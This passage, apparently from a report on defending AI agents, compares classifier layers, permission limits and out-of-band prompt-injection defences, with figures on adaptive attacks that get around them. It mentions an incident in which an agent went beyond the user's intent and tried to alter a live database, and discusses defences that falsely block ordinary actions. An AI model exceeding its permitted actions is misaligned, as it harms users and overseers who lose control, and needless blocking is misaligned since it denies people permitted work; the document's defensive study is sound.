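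The operator should test the remaining candidates on the harmful cases that the existing layer missed. Suppose that layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful cases. A similar judge that also misses 100, including 50 of the same ones, would catch the other 50. An independent rule layer that misses half of all harmful cases would also catch about 50 of the 100. The operator can then choose the one that costs less or refuses fewer harmless requests. With 100 cases, the margin of error on the share caught is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between candidates could easily be chance.

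The operator should test the assembled stack by attacking it, because Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers are good.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An operator can also restrict an agent's tools, data and credentials instead of adding another classifier. Anthropic logged an incident in which one of its agents went beyond what the user intended and tried to change the structure of a live database. Read-only access would block that action even if a classifier failed to recognise it as harmful. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which an agent can't misuse if it never receives them.

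Tests of this approach look promising. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that check an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. The developers of one, Progent, reported that it cut the success rate of indirect injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. Another, CaMeL, stopped every attack of the kind it was designed for, but its agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

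Most of those figures come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defences existed. Twelve earlier defences, which mostly tried to recognise hostile text or train the model to ignore it, also did well on fixed tests. When attackers adapted to them, most failed more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent with a prompt written to get around it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attacks and 25.8% with no defence. The test used one attack template and a small model, so a stronger attacker might do better.

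Limits on permissions also cause false refusals, because an agent may need a permission nobody expected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure these refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a way to do this. At each step of a task, the tester checks whether the defence would allow several possible actions, including some the agent did not propose, and compares the results with what the task requires. This reveals permissions that are too broad even if the agent never used them.

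Defences that work on simple tasks can be much more disruptive on complicated ones. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several kinds of defence on tasks whose steps change as the agent works, and most blocked too much. With the best defence, the agent completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on an older, simpler test.

Classifiers around an agent also use more tokens. In the coding tasks of *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two guards that called a model around every tool use roughly quadrupled the number of tokens. False refusals also build up over a long task. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode", in which classifiers approve or block actions so that the user isn't asked each time. gu-log (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's tests, reports that the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and the full cascade 0.4%. If such errors were independent, an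 agent taking 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block with the full cascade, and would almost certainly have one with the first stage alone.

That improvement came with more misses. The full cascade missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this system is the default on most of the company's individual and team plans.

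Permissions are a better choice than another classifier when the operator can specify in advance what a task doesn't need. An agent that summarises sales figures doesn't need to delete records, so removing that ability causes no false refusals. But permissions don't prevent harmful use of an action the task requires. An agent that must send email can still send the wrong file to the wrong person, and a classifier may be the only automatic check left.

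Those remaining cases may also be hard for the classifier, because a harmful action that fits within a task's permissions often looks like an ordinary part of the task. Permissions and classifiers could then fail together even though they work in different ways. Yang lists permission-based gates among the mechanisms the study did not test. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.
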